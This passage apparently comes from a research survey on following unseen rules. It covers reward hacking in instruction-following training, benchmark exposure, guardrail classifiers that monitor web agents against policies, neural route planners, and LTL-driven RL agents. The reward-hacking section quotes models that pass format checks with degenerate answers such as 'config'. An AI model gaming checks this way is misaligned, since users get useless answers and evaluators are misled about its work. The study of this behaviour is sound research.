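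This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured it by repeating the training on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10. For example, when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, one trained model answered only "config".

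Lower ratings after training don't by themselves prove that training did harm, because a strict rule can make any answer worse. For example, nobody can write a good recipe in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Yoon and colleagues therefore looked separately at prompts where the model had satisfied the rule both before and after training, and found that the average rating still fell by 1.26 points. The rule can't explain this drop, because the answers from before training followed it too.

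The damage was greatest for rules about words, where the compliance rate also rose most. Answers to those prompts became much shorter, and a short answer has fewer words that can break a rule. Shorter answers may also explain part of Tülu's rise from 7.0 to 48.1 on word rules. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the median length of answers to their validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. At step 180, the model had gained 16 points on IFBench but lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, and 0.8 on another benchmark, ComplexBench.

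### Rewards that protect the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix the reward by adding a second model that rates general answer quality. An answer that passes at least one check gains a point if its rating is above 7 and loses half a point if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 25.5 before training and 44.6 with the original reward. Most of the gain on new rules disappeared when the reward included answer quality, although this run may have been shorter, which could explain some of the difference.

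Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, avoids the need for a second model. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, rules $c$ and answer $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is high if the answer satisfies the rules, which the checking programs measure. The second is high if the answer is a likely response to the request alone, and the usual reward leaves this term out. For one of the five models, the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning, the average log-likelihood per token (roughly, per word) fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during ordinary training, which means the typical token's probability dropped from 22% to 0.3%.

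Simply rewarding likelihood also fails, because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on the same model, its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF instead rewards likelihoods within a range. Before training, the model answers each request twice, once with the rules and once without. The likelihood of the first answer given the request alone sets the lower limit, and that of the second sets the upper limit. During training, an answer inside the range gets a small bonus if it passes at least one check. An answer below the range keeps only the reward for the rules, and an answer above it gets no reward.

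| Training (average of five models) | IFBench | Answer quality, 1–10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Reward for rules only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

The gain on new rules is 7.7 points with CALIF and 18 points without it. The smaller figure is probably a better estimate of how much training on other rules helps a model follow new ones while still doing its task. It may understate the benefit for some uses, since a company whose software rejects any answer in the wrong format would accept slightly worse answers to get higher compliance.

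A different approach is to include rules about content, so that the model can't get the full reward without addressing the request. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, use code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check content and style. They trained an early version of Tülu 3 on only these five types of rule. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, with gains on most of the rule types it was not trained on, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. However, the low starting score left a lot of room for improvement, and a second model, which started higher on AlpacaEval, fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

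Goldstein and colleagues' own training set also rewards content, by specifying what each section of a document must cover. Training on it prevented the collapse in length, but added only 0.8 points on IFBench and 0.9 on AdvancedIF. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) found similarly modest transfer with a reward that averages over 48 types of rule. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5 points on IFEval but only 0.4 to 2.6 points on four benchmarks whose rules differ from those in training. When the reward or the test makes it hard for a model to neglect the task, training on some rules still seems to help it follow new ones, but usually by a few points rather than twenty.

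### Whether a published test still contains unseen rules

IFBench scores have risen quickly. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led the *IFBench Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each. The company had already dropped IFBench from its overall index of model intelligence in June, saying that the benchmark no longer distinguished the leading models well enough (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

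The rise doesn't show that models have become equally good at following rules they have never seen. IFBench's rules and checking programs have been public since July 2025, so developers can train on them directly, and text about them may end up in training data by accident. Developers can also come close to the test without copying it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses a large language model to expand a pool of handwritten rules into prompts with two to six rules each, and to write a Python check for every rule. A big enough collection of such prompts will contain many of IFBench's rules in some form. *Rufus-Air* also tracked the IFBench score during training. If developers use such a score to choose between versions of a model, the test influences the result even if none of its rules appears in the training data.

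High scores can also hide poor answers. Yoon and colleagues found that leading models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the requests. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that got a quality rating of 9.33. When a rule was added that the answer must include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.

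None of this proves that the top models trained on the test, and reasoning before answering may account for much of the rise. A tester could check for exposure by writing new rules and keeping them private. The new rules might be harder than the old ones, a problem that also complicates the comparison between IFEval and IFBench, but models from before July 2025 can serve as a control. If those models scored 40% on both sets, while a 2026 model scored 83% on the published rules and 65% on the private ones, the sets would be about equally hard and the 18-point gap would suggest exposure to the published test. Artificial Analysis has begun to use more private test sets in its index, partly to prevent gaming. However, a private set could leak, and outsiders can't check its rules for near-copies of common training rules, as they can with IFBench.

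### Judging an agent against written policies

A model can also receive a new rule to judge whether someone else followed it. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) study this in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* with PolicyGuardBench, which first appeared in October 2025. Its cases come from 733 traces of an AI agent using websites in five domains: a forum, a map service, a code repository, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. GPT-4o wrote two or three policies for each trace, such as "do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". Wen and colleagues paired the 2,195 policies that remained after selection with traces to produce about 60,000 cases. For most cases, another language model labelled whether the trace violated the policy, following guidelines based on human labels.

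PolicyGuard-4B is a classifier with 4 billion parameters, trained to read a policy and an agent's trace and decide whether the agent broke the policy. It was right in 90.1% of the standard test cases. Without this training, the same model was right in 69.0% and a model with 70 billion parameters in 90.5%, so the main advantage of the training is that it makes a small, fast model nearly as accurate as a large one.

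In the standard test, no trace appears in both the training and test data, but policies can. Each policy occurs in about 27 cases on average, so the classifier has probably been trained on nearly every policy in the test and is applying those rules to new behaviour.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues left one domain out of training at a time. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the four domains in training and 90.8% on the fifth. The small drop is good evidence that the classifier can work on an unfamiliar website. The drop may even overstate the difficulty of unfamiliar websites, because 93.3% is higher than the 90.1% in the standard test. This may be because the tests on familiar domains reused traces from training, or because the mix of cases differed.

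The policies for a held-out domain have new wording and mention different buttons, but they are of types the model has already seen, so holding out a domain is not the same as holding out a rule. A model that has learned to check for a confirmation before "Delete" in a code repository has little more to learn to check for one before "Place order" in a shop. GPT-4o wrote the policies for all five domains, so they probably share many patterns like this. The domains also overlap. When the online shop was held out, its administration pages stayed in the training data, and the shop had the highest accuracy of any held-out domain, at 91.7%.

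To hold out a type of rule, Wen and colleagues would need to keep all five domains in training and remove every policy of that type, such as limits on total spending. Spending limits would be a hard test because the classifier has to add up amounts over many steps, whereas a confirmation policy only requires it to find one action before another. Many of PolicyGuard-4B's errors already involve cumulative rules it was trained on. There are enough policies to run this test and repeat it for several types.

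The labels limit how precisely any of these tests can measure compliance. When people relabelled 287 of the cases, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time. A classifier with 90.8% accuracy therefore matches the labels about as well as people do, and some of its remaining advantage on familiar domains could come from learning the labelling model's tendencies.

Accuracy is even less informative when the classifier is given only the first few actions. PolicyGuard-4B scored 91.0% after one action and 81.9% after five. Llama-3.2-3B, which misses most violations in full traces, also scored 90.9% after one action. Few agents have broken a policy by then, so answering "no violation" almost every time would probably give the same result. Wen and colleagues suggest instead that the first action often reveals what the agent intends, but this does not easily explain Llama-3.2-3B's score.

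Wen and colleagues also used the classifier to block an agent's actions before they took effect. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, which would match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49. Unlike hard enforcement with ordinary code, such a filter can apply policies that nobody has written as a formula, but it will let some violations through.

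## Route planners facing constraints they were not trained on

In the vehicle routing problem, a planner looks for the shortest set of routes that lets vehicles from a depot visit every customer. The basic version limits how much each vehicle can carry. Variants add other constraints, such as delivery time windows, a maximum route length, or backhauls, where some customers hand over goods to take back to the depot. In open-route variants, vehicles don't have to return to the depot. Researchers train neural networks on some variants and test them on others, much as IFBench tests language models on output rules they did not practise. In the routing tests, ordinary code blocks any stop that would break a constraint, so the routes comply regardless of what the network has learned. The tests therefore measure how much longer the routes get when the constraint is unfamiliar.

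### Building a route one stop at a time

A typical neural solver starts at the depot and scores every unvisited customer, using the customers' locations and demands and the vehicle's current state. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a customer, updates the state and repeats. When a vehicle can't take on more customers, it returns to the depot and the solver plans a route for the next vehicle. Most recent solvers are trained by reinforcement learning, with shorter total distance as the reward.

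Early solvers needed a separate network for each variant. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Learning for Routing Problem with Cross-Problem Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained one network for several, using a method they call attribute composition. They describe a variant as a set $S$ of switched-on attributes. Each attribute has a rule for updating the vehicle's state, and most also have a mask, which is a list of customers the vehicle must not visit next. The combined mask at step $t$ is

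$$m_t = V_t \cup \bigcup_{j \in S} m_t^j$$

where $V_t$ contains the customers already visited and $m_t^j$ is the mask for attribute $j$.

Suppose a vehicle with a capacity of 10 has already committed 8 units to earlier stops. Customers A, B and C need 1, 2 and 4 units. Only 2 units are left, so the capacity mask removes C. Now switch on time windows, and let the current time be 5:

| Customer | Needs | Arrival time | Time window | Capacity mask | Time mask |
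| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 7 | 2 to 6 | Allows | Removes |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 to 12 | Allows | Allows |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 to 10 | Removes | Allows |

The combined mask removes A and C, so the vehicle can only go to B or back to the depot. If it goes to B, it waits until 9. If unloading then takes 1 unit of time, the update rule sets the clock to $\max(8, 9) + 1 = 10$. The time mask also checks whether the vehicle can return to the depot before it closes. If B were 4 units of time from the depot and the depot closed at 13, the mask would remove B as well, because the vehicle would return at 14, and all three customers would have to wait for another vehicle.

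All of this is code, so a network with random weights would produce routes that comply just as well. The network learns to choose among the remaining stops, and a bad choice makes the route longer.

### How much the network adds

Researchers measure solution quality with the optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution's cost exceeds the lowest known cost. For example, a cost of 10.4 against a lowest known cost of 10.0 is a gap of 4%. The best known solution usually comes from a conventional solver and may not be optimal, so a neural solver that finds a better one has a negative gap.

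Liu and colleagues trained their network on five variants: capacity alone, and capacity plus one of time windows, open routes, backhauls or duration limits (their term for a maximum route length). They tested it on unseen combinations of these attributes. For comparison, they gave the same masks to two networks of an earlier design, each trained on a single variant. The table shows the gaps in percent for problems with 100 customers.

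| Attributes besides capacity | Trained on capacity only | Trained on time windows | Trained on five variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backhauls, duration limit | 11.4 | 60.3 | 4.5 |
| Open routes, duration limit | 21.4 | 91.8 | 4.6 |
| Backhauls, time windows | 48.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Open routes, duration limit, time windows | 54.2 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Open routes, backhauls, time windows | 54.7 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

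Since the masks are the same in every column, the differences come from what the networks learned. With time windows, the capacity-only network's routes are about 50% longer than the reference routes. On the last two variants, the network does slightly worse than simple insertion rules that involve no learning, which have gaps of 49% to 52%. So a network can comply perfectly with a constraint it was not trained on and still plan very bad routes.

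The unified network does much better overall, but its advantage on the last three rows is tiny. A network that had never trained on open routes did almost as well on open routes with time windows. This suggests that the unified network combined its experience of the two attributes poorly. Results for 50 customers support this. A network trained with every attribute switched on at once had a gap of only 0.9% on open routes with a duration limit and time windows, while the unified network's gap was 7.7%. (Training on everything at once is no general solution, because that network's gap on plain open routes was 50%.)

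### URS and its 110 variants

*URS* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) describes a solver that uses one network to handle 110 routing problem variants, including 99 it was not trained on.

URS describes every stop in every variant in the same format, which Zhou and colleagues call a unified data representation. The format contains the stop's position, six numbers (demand, prize, penalty, earliest and latest arrival, and service time) and five yes/no entries, such as whether the stop is a depot and whether routes are open. URS sets any entry that a variant doesn't use to zero. A separate list of 13 yes/no values records which kinds of information the variant uses. A small network turns this list into the weights of the decoder, the part that picks the next stop. A variant with a new list therefore gets its own decoder weights without further training.

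The format doesn't have to describe every constraint, because the masks enforce them. For variants with a capacity limit, the only running state the decoder receives is the vehicle's remaining load, not the current time or the length of the route so far.

URS's average gap was 2.74% on the 11 variants it was trained on and 7.05% on 11 widely studied variants it had not seen. Part of the difference is that the training variants are easier. When Zhou and colleagues trained another version of URS on all 22 variants, its gap still averaged 4.9% on the 11 that the original had not seen. So only about 2 points of the 7.05% seem to come from the variants being new.

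The other unseen variants are harder for URS. Two constraints never occur in its training. Under backhaul priority, a vehicle must finish its deliveries before it collects any goods. With multiple depots, each vehicle must return to the depot where it started. The next table averages the gaps that Zhou and colleagues report for each group, excluding variants where distances depend on the direction of travel.

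| Group of variants | Number | Average gap (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen in training | 11 | 2.7 |
| New combinations, one depot | 11 | 7.0 |
| With backhaul priority | 8 | 14.4 |
| With multiple depots | 16 | About 24 |
| With both | 8 | 30.6 |

The first row includes two variants with direction-dependent distances, but this barely affects the comparison. The difference in reference solvers is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues used PyVRP for multiple depots, but OR-Tools for most of the new combinations and all the single-depot priority variants. OR-Tools gave clearly worse solutions than PyVRP in their tests on larger problems. A weaker reference makes a gap look smaller, so part of the jump for multiple depots may come from the change of reference, but that change can't explain why backhaul priority doubles the gap.

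### Whether these are really new constraints

In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (February 2026), Ba, Lin and colleagues object to much of the evidence for solvers that work across variants. They argue that generalisation extends at best to new combinations of known attributes, and that at worst the tests contain nothing new. In practice nobody can list every constraint in advance, so success on recombined attributes does not show that a solver can handle a new constraint that a company introduces. Four of the survey's authors also worked on URS.

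The objection applies fully to the experiment by Liu and colleagues, since each tested attribute also occurs in training, but it applies less to URS. Of the 99 unseen variants, 64 involve backhaul priority, multiple depots or both, and URS produced complete, valid routes for these without retraining. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of the solver by Liu and colleagues on the 32 of these variants where distances don't depend on direction, and it also completed routes for them. URS's advantage was clearest on the eight variants with both constraints, where its average gap was 30.6%, compared with 46.4% for the older solver.

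But the network's inputs did not specify these constraints. URS's list of 13 values is the same for a problem with backhaul priority as for one with ordinary backhauls, and the same for a problem with several depots as for one with a single depot. The individual stops do show which ones are depots, but no input indicates that a vehicle must return to its own depot. The rule is in the code but not in the network's inputs, so the network can detect it only when the mask removes a stop.

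With backhaul priority, this could easily lead to longer routes. Suppose a vehicle with three deliveries left passes a customer who has goods to collect. Stopping there is sensible under ordinary backhauls, but under backhaul priority the mask allows the stop and then rules out all three deliveries, so another vehicle has to make them. The plan complies, but a planner that accounted for the rule would have finished the deliveries before returning to collect the goods.

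An experiment with known constraints shows how much this kind of information helps the network. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of URS without the six numbers for each stop, so only the mask accounted for the time windows. Its gap on the variant with time windows was 23.7%, compared with 6.8% for the full version. The six numbers also include demand, but removing them raised the gap on the capacity-only variant by just 1.5 points, so most of the difference probably comes from losing the time-window information.

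Duration limits also look like a new constraint, because no training variant combines one with deliveries. URS's gap on capacity with a duration limit was only 0.43%, but a tighter limit would be a better test. Liu and colleagues used the same limit and noted that routes easily satisfy it, so a network that ignores it will do well. For the same reason, it hardly matters here that the 13 values again don't indicate the limit.

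Even new combinations of familiar attributes can make a route planner perform much worse. URS was trained on open routes and on distances that depend on direction, and its gap was about 3% on each. On a variant that combined the two, its gap was 37.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of training on a combination. The original URS was trained on open routes with time windows. They replaced this variant with one that has a duration limit, so the new version was trained on open routes and time windows only separately. Its gap on the combination was 15.5%, compared with 5.1% for the original. When they added backhauls, which neither version had been trained on together with open routes or time windows, the gap was 27.5% for the new version and 13.8% for the original. This resembles the puzzle experiment by Gangloff and Hůla, where the network did much worse on pairs of rules that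 had never been active together. Ba and colleagues may therefore be too generous when their objection treats recombination as something these solvers can already do.

URS partly addresses the objection by showing that a solver can accept a constraint from outside its training if someone writes the mask, but the routes get worse as unfamiliar constraints accumulate. Ba and colleagues recommend moving away from fixed-length lists of attributes, but URS still uses one. Neither its 13 values nor its description of a stop can represent a constraint such as "no more than two refrigerated deliveries per route".

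The results for URS also lack a simple baseline. The nearest-neighbour method, which always picks the closest permitted customer as the next stop, can use the same masks and needs no training. Ba and colleagues ran it on 110 benchmark problems with only a capacity limit, and its average gap was 20.4%. On the five problems with between 1,000 and 10,000 customers, it beat several neural solvers. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for multi-depot problems, but URS's average gap of 24% there is large enough that it may plan no better than the nearest-neighbour method.

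### When masks fail

A mask checks one stop at a time, so it guarantees a complete plan only if the vehicle always has a feasible next move. In most of the variants above, the vehicle can return to the depot and another can be sent out. Researchers choose their test problems so that this works. For example, Zhou and colleagues place customers in a square with sides of length 1 and set the duration limit to 3. The longest possible round trip to one customer is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, so a fresh vehicle can always serve at least one more customer.

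Ba and colleagues point out that step-by-step masking doesn't work for the travelling salesman problem with time windows, in which one vehicle must visit every customer on time. Suppose customers A and B are each two hours from the start and two hours from each other. A accepts deliveries until hour 10 and B until hour 3. The vehicle could meet both deadlines by visiting B first, but the mask also allows A as the first stop, since the vehicle would arrive there at hour 2. From A, it can't reach B until hour 4, which is too late, so the mask removes B and the route can't continue.

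In this case, the code could check one step further and reject A because it makes B unreachable. That isn't always enough, because the vehicle might be able to reach either of two remaining customers in time but not both, whatever the order. To rule out every dead end, the code would have to check after each possible stop whether some complete route still exists, which can be as hard as the original problem. The filter on immediate violations in the Latin square experiments also couldn't rule out every dead end. A company with a fixed number of vehicles can face the same problem, because it may have no spare vehicle to send.

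None of URS's 110 variants requires a single vehicle to meet every customer's time window, so its results don't show how well it would solve such problems. The network itself has to learn to avoid dead ends on them. A tester would need to report how often it finds a complete valid route as well as the gap on the routes it completes, because otherwise a solver that fails on all the difficult problems could have the smallest average gap.

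## Agents given task formulas they have not seen

A route planner complies with every constraint because code removes the forbidden stops, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such code. Researchers give the agent a task as an LTL formula and count how often it breaks the formula. The formula is a supplied rule, since the agent first receives it at test time. The agent learns by trial and error in a simulator, so no old records contradict the formula. These experiments therefore test whether an agent can follow an unfamiliar rule, but not whether it can drop an old habit that the rule forbids.

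### From a formula to subgoals

Suppose a robot must avoid zone $a$ until it reaches zone $b$, and must then eventually reach zone $c$. In LTL, the task is

$$\neg a \; U \; (b \wedge F\,c)$$

Standard software turns such a formula into an automaton. If the zones don't overlap, this one has four states:

| State | Reach | Avoid | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $b$ | $a$ | Entering $b$ leads to "$b$ reached", entering $a$ leads to "failed" |
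| $b$ reached | $c$ | Nothing | Entering $c$ leads to "done" |
| Done | Nothing | Nothing | The task stays complete |
| Failed | – | – | Nothing can repair the violation |

Visiting $c$ before $b$ changes nothing, and once the robot has reached $b$, it may enter $a$. The task therefore has two subgoals: reach $b$ while avoiding $a$, then reach $c$. If a formula contains "or", its automaton can have several paths to completion, and the agent has to choose one. Tasks that never end, such as visiting $b$ and $c$ again and again, need a Büchi automaton, which accepts any run that keeps returning to an accepting state.

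### What the network receives

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, gave the network the formula itself. A graph neural network reads the formula's syntax tree, and after every step, code rewrites the formula so that only the unfinished part remains. If $\sigma$ is the set of conditions that are true now, the rule for "until" is

$$\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi\,U\,\psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \big(\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge (\varphi\,U\,\psi)\big)$$

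In the example, the formula stays the same while the robot is outside both $a$ and $b$. If the robot enters $a$, the formula becomes false and the agent gets a reward of −1. If it enters $b$, the formula simplifies to $F\,c$, and when it reaches $c$, the formula becomes true and the agent gets a reward of +1. The agent needs no memory because the rewritten formula contains everything that matters about the past. However, the network has to learn from experience what the operators mean, and a formula with a new structure is an unfamiliar input.

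In DeepLTL, a 2025 method by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate, the automaton handles the formula's operators rather than the network. Code searches for paths from the automaton's current state to an accepting state and lists the subgoals along each path. The network then receives a whole sequence, in this example "reach $b$, avoid $a$" followed by "reach $c$", so it can take later subgoals into account.

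*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) describes GenZ-LTL, a method that gives the network only the current subgoal. In training, the agent gets a random subgoal, and a new one each time it succeeds. The agent has a separate distance reading for each colour of zone. To simplify the network's input, code merges these into two sets, one for the zone to reach and one for everything to avoid, so the input does not show which colour is which.

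GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint in training, instead of just adding a penalty to the reward. For each subgoal, one network uses the simplified observation to estimate the reward, and another estimates the worst violation to expect. When the automaton offers several subgoals, the agent multiplies the expected violation by a learned weight, subtracts the result from the expected reward, and picks the subgoal with the highest score. If the agent can't reach the chosen subgoal within a time limit, it switches to another.

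StructLTL, from Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, returns to sequences but describes each subgoal with a short logical formula. Suppose the robot can move on whenever $a$ is true and $c$ is false, whatever the values of $b$ and $d$. DeepLTL lists the four combinations that qualify, while StructLTL writes $a \wedge \neg c$. The network represents this formula by combining what it has learned about $a$ and about $c$, which should help with combinations it never practised. An attention mechanism then adjusts the representation of the current subgoal in light of later ones, giving more weight to the nearer ones. (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in an earlier paper with the same title, encoded the formulas with a graph neural network and tested the method in an environment based on chess.)

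All four methods rely on code to determine which conditions are true at each moment, such as whether the robot is in a blue zone. Jackermeier and colleagues list this as a limitation. If a network had to learn the conditions from camera images, it could learn the wrong concepts, as happened with the driving systems that confuse pedestrians with red lights.

### Success and violation rates

Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL in two environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells. In ZoneEnv, a robot steers among randomly placed zones of four colours. The researchers took eight test formulas from earlier work on DeepLTL and wrote eight harder ones. One of these requires the robot to avoid magenta and yellow until it reaches blue, then avoid green until it reaches yellow, then reach green, and then avoid blue until it reaches magenta.

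The table gives success and violation rates in percent. In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of time. The RAD-embeddings method gives the network a pretrained numerical summary of the whole automaton.

| Formulas | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters, four from earlier work | 87 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 0 |
| Letters, four harder | 76 / 1 | 82 / 7 | 95 / 0 |
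| Zones, four from earlier work | 91 / 4 | 94 / 4 | 99 / 1 |
| Zones, four harder | 87 / 3 | 70 / 0 | 98 / 1 |

LTL2Action did much worse, with success rates between 3% and 36% on the harder zone formulas. On those formulas, RAD-embeddings almost never broke a rule but left about 30% of the tasks unfinished.

GenZ-LTL's safety advantage was larger on tasks that never end. In a test by Guo and colleagues, the robot had to keep visiting blue and green without ever touching yellow or magenta, in episodes ten times as long as in training. DeepLTL broke the rule in 39% of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 7%.

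These comparisons probably understate DeepLTL's success rate in LetterWorld slightly. Guo and colleagues always used each network's most probable action, whereas the original DeepLTL tests there sampled actions from the network's probabilities. Sampling raised DeepLTL's success rate, but also its violation rate. The experiments also lack a baseline with hard enforcement. In LetterWorld, a few lines of code could block any move onto a forbidden letter, which would remove violations for every method. Enforcement would be harder for a robot with momentum, which might not stop in time.

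*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the group behind GenZ-LTL, separates formulas that resemble the training tasks from those that don't. In the zone environment, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 84% on the similar formulas to 71% on the others, while GenZ-LTL's fell only from 98% to 96%.

The drop is small because GenZ-LTL's network encounters almost nothing new. Its training covers every feasible subgoal, so an unseen formula only puts familiar subgoals in a new order, and the automaton handles the order. The results are good evidence that splitting the task this way works, but they don't show that the network has learned to interpret formulas.

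For StructLTL, Jackermeier and colleagues changed the zone environment so that all green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. They also built a warehouse environment where an agent carries crates and vases between regions and several conditions can be true at once, such as "carrying a crate" and "in region B". StructLTL and DeepLTL trained on sequences of at most two subgoals. The table gives average success rates in percent.

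| Test formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zones, five ordinary tasks | 59 | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| Zones, three tasks that require planning ahead | 33 | 85 | 55 | 93 |
| Warehouse, ten tasks | 41 | 77 | 75 | 93 |

StructLTL's violation rates were also generally lower than those of the other methods. The warehouse comparison puts GenZ-LTL at a disadvantage, because its simplified observations require the same kind of reading for every condition, and "carrying a crate" can't be measured as a distance to a zone. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore tested a version without this component. On the ordinary zone tasks, where GenZ-LTL could use it, GenZ-LTL was as successful as StructLTL and needed fewer steps.

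### How new the formulas were

A formula can be new only because it is longer than those seen in training. StructLTL kept a high success rate on chains of up to 12 subgoals after training on at most two, and GenZ-LTL did well on chains of 12 zones. This is not a demanding test for GenZ-LTL, since its network still receives one subgoal at a time and the main difficulty is finishing before time runs out.

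Adding forbidden conditions also makes a task harder, because the agent has less room to move. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of letters the agent had to avoid at once in *SpecRLBench*, violations rose substantially for the methods that don't treat safety as a separate constraint. GenZ-LTL had the fewest violations, but its success rate fell too.

Agents can also be tested on new combinations of familiar conditions, like the recombined attributes in the routing tests. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in the warehouse on combinations of at most two conditions and tested them on combinations of three, such as carrying a crate and a vase while in region A. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes, depending on the task, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL and 45% to 77% for GenZ-LTL without simplified observations. These results are better evidence that a network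 can generalise than the results on longer chains, because the network has to represent a subgoal it never practised.

The most demanding change is a new basic condition, one that did not appear in training. Guo and colleagues trained GenZ-LTL with four colours and tested it with up to ten. Its success rate was 96% with the original four and 93% with ten, and violations stayed at 2% to 3%. The other methods can't do this without retraining, because they learn a separate representation for each colour. But code turns the new colour into "reach" or "avoid" before the network receives it, so the test resembles Elkoussy and Perez's experiment with renamed tools. Adding a condition that the agent observes in another way, such as a speed limit, would be much harder, and Guo and colleagues say this remains an open problem.

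*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions with numbers. "The gripper is at position $(x, y, z)$" can refer to any position, and the network receives the coordinates as part of its goal. With these numerical conditions and extra rewards for getting closer to a subgoal, StructLTL succeeded in 76% to 97% of episodes on tasks where a robot arm moves cubes. Without the extra rewards, it almost always failed. The agent can accept new values, but the kinds of condition and their ranges of values are the same in all tasks, so a speed limit would still be new to an agent trained only on positions.

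### Whether one subgoal at a time is short-sighted

An agent that considers only its current subgoal can complete it in a way that makes the next one impossible. Suppose a robot must reach zone $b$ while avoiding zone $a$, and then reach zone $c$. Zone $b$ occurs in two rooms, zone $c$ in only one of them, and each door locks behind the robot. The first subgoal is equally easy in both rooms, so an agent that doesn't know about $c$ has no reason to prefer the room that contains it. Vaezipoor and colleagues built a small grid world of this kind in 2021. The short-sighted agent solved 50% of its tasks, while LTL2Action learned to choose the correct room.

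The purple zones create the same problem, since a robot that needs both green and purple has to visit green first. Jackermeier and colleagues tested four formulas that depend on this. The second column below gives the success rate of an agent that picks at random among the subgoals available at each step and always reaches the one it picks. If the task is to visit yellow and then green, and also purple at some point, this agent has to choose correctly twice, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. All figures are percentages.

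| Task | Random choice | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purple and green | 50 | 51 | 90 | 95 |
| Purple or red, then green | 50 | 49 | 77 | 95 |
| Purple; also yellow then green, with no red before yellow | 25 | 25 | 58 | 84 |
| Purple; also red, yellow, then green, with no red between the last two | 12.5 | 13 | 47 | 81 |

GenZ-LTL does almost exactly as well as random choice. It probably goes to whichever zone is easiest to reach, which is wrong about half the time because the zones are placed at random. Its time limit doesn't help, since switching subgoals can't bring the green zones back. The methods differ in other ways too, but Jackermeier and colleagues also trained a version of StructLTL that receives only the first subgoal. That version learned quickly at first but stopped improving before it reached the level of the full version.

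Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted and can fail on tasks that are possible. They argue that looking ahead has more drawbacks than benefits. With 20 possible subgoals, there are 400 sequences of two and 8,000 of three, so training can cover only a small share of the longer ones, and the network may perform poorly on an unfamiliar sequence. The agent may also be unable to see the zones it will need later. When Guo and colleagues limited the agent's view to half of the environment, GenZ-LTL still did better than DeepLTL.

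Their main experiments support this argument, but no zone or letter in those experiments blocks a later goal, so a poor choice usually just makes the route longer. On the four zone formulas from earlier work, GenZ-LTL needed an average of 255 steps and DeepLTL 220. On the four harder formulas, GenZ-LTL was faster, averaging 409 steps to DeepLTL's 505. StructLTL's results also weaken the argument about unfamiliar sequences, because StructLTL looks ahead and still handles sequences six times as long as those it was trained on. Vaezipoor and colleagues also thought it reasonable to expect short-sighted methods to generalise better, but did not find this in their experiments.

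The choice therefore depends mostly on the environment. If early choices can't block later goals and the conditions all look alike to the agent's sensors, GenZ-LTL is simple and very safe, and it can handle new colours, which StructLTL can't. If actions can be irreversible, the agent needs to look ahead. Developers who know about the irreversible effect could also write it into the task. Adding "avoid purple until green" to the formula would forbid purple during the first subgoal, and GenZ-LTL should then visit the zones in the right order. Nobody has tested this on the purple zones, and it only works for effects the developers know about, whereas StructLTL learned about them by trial and error in the case of the purple zones.

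## Teaching a language model its specification before showing it examples

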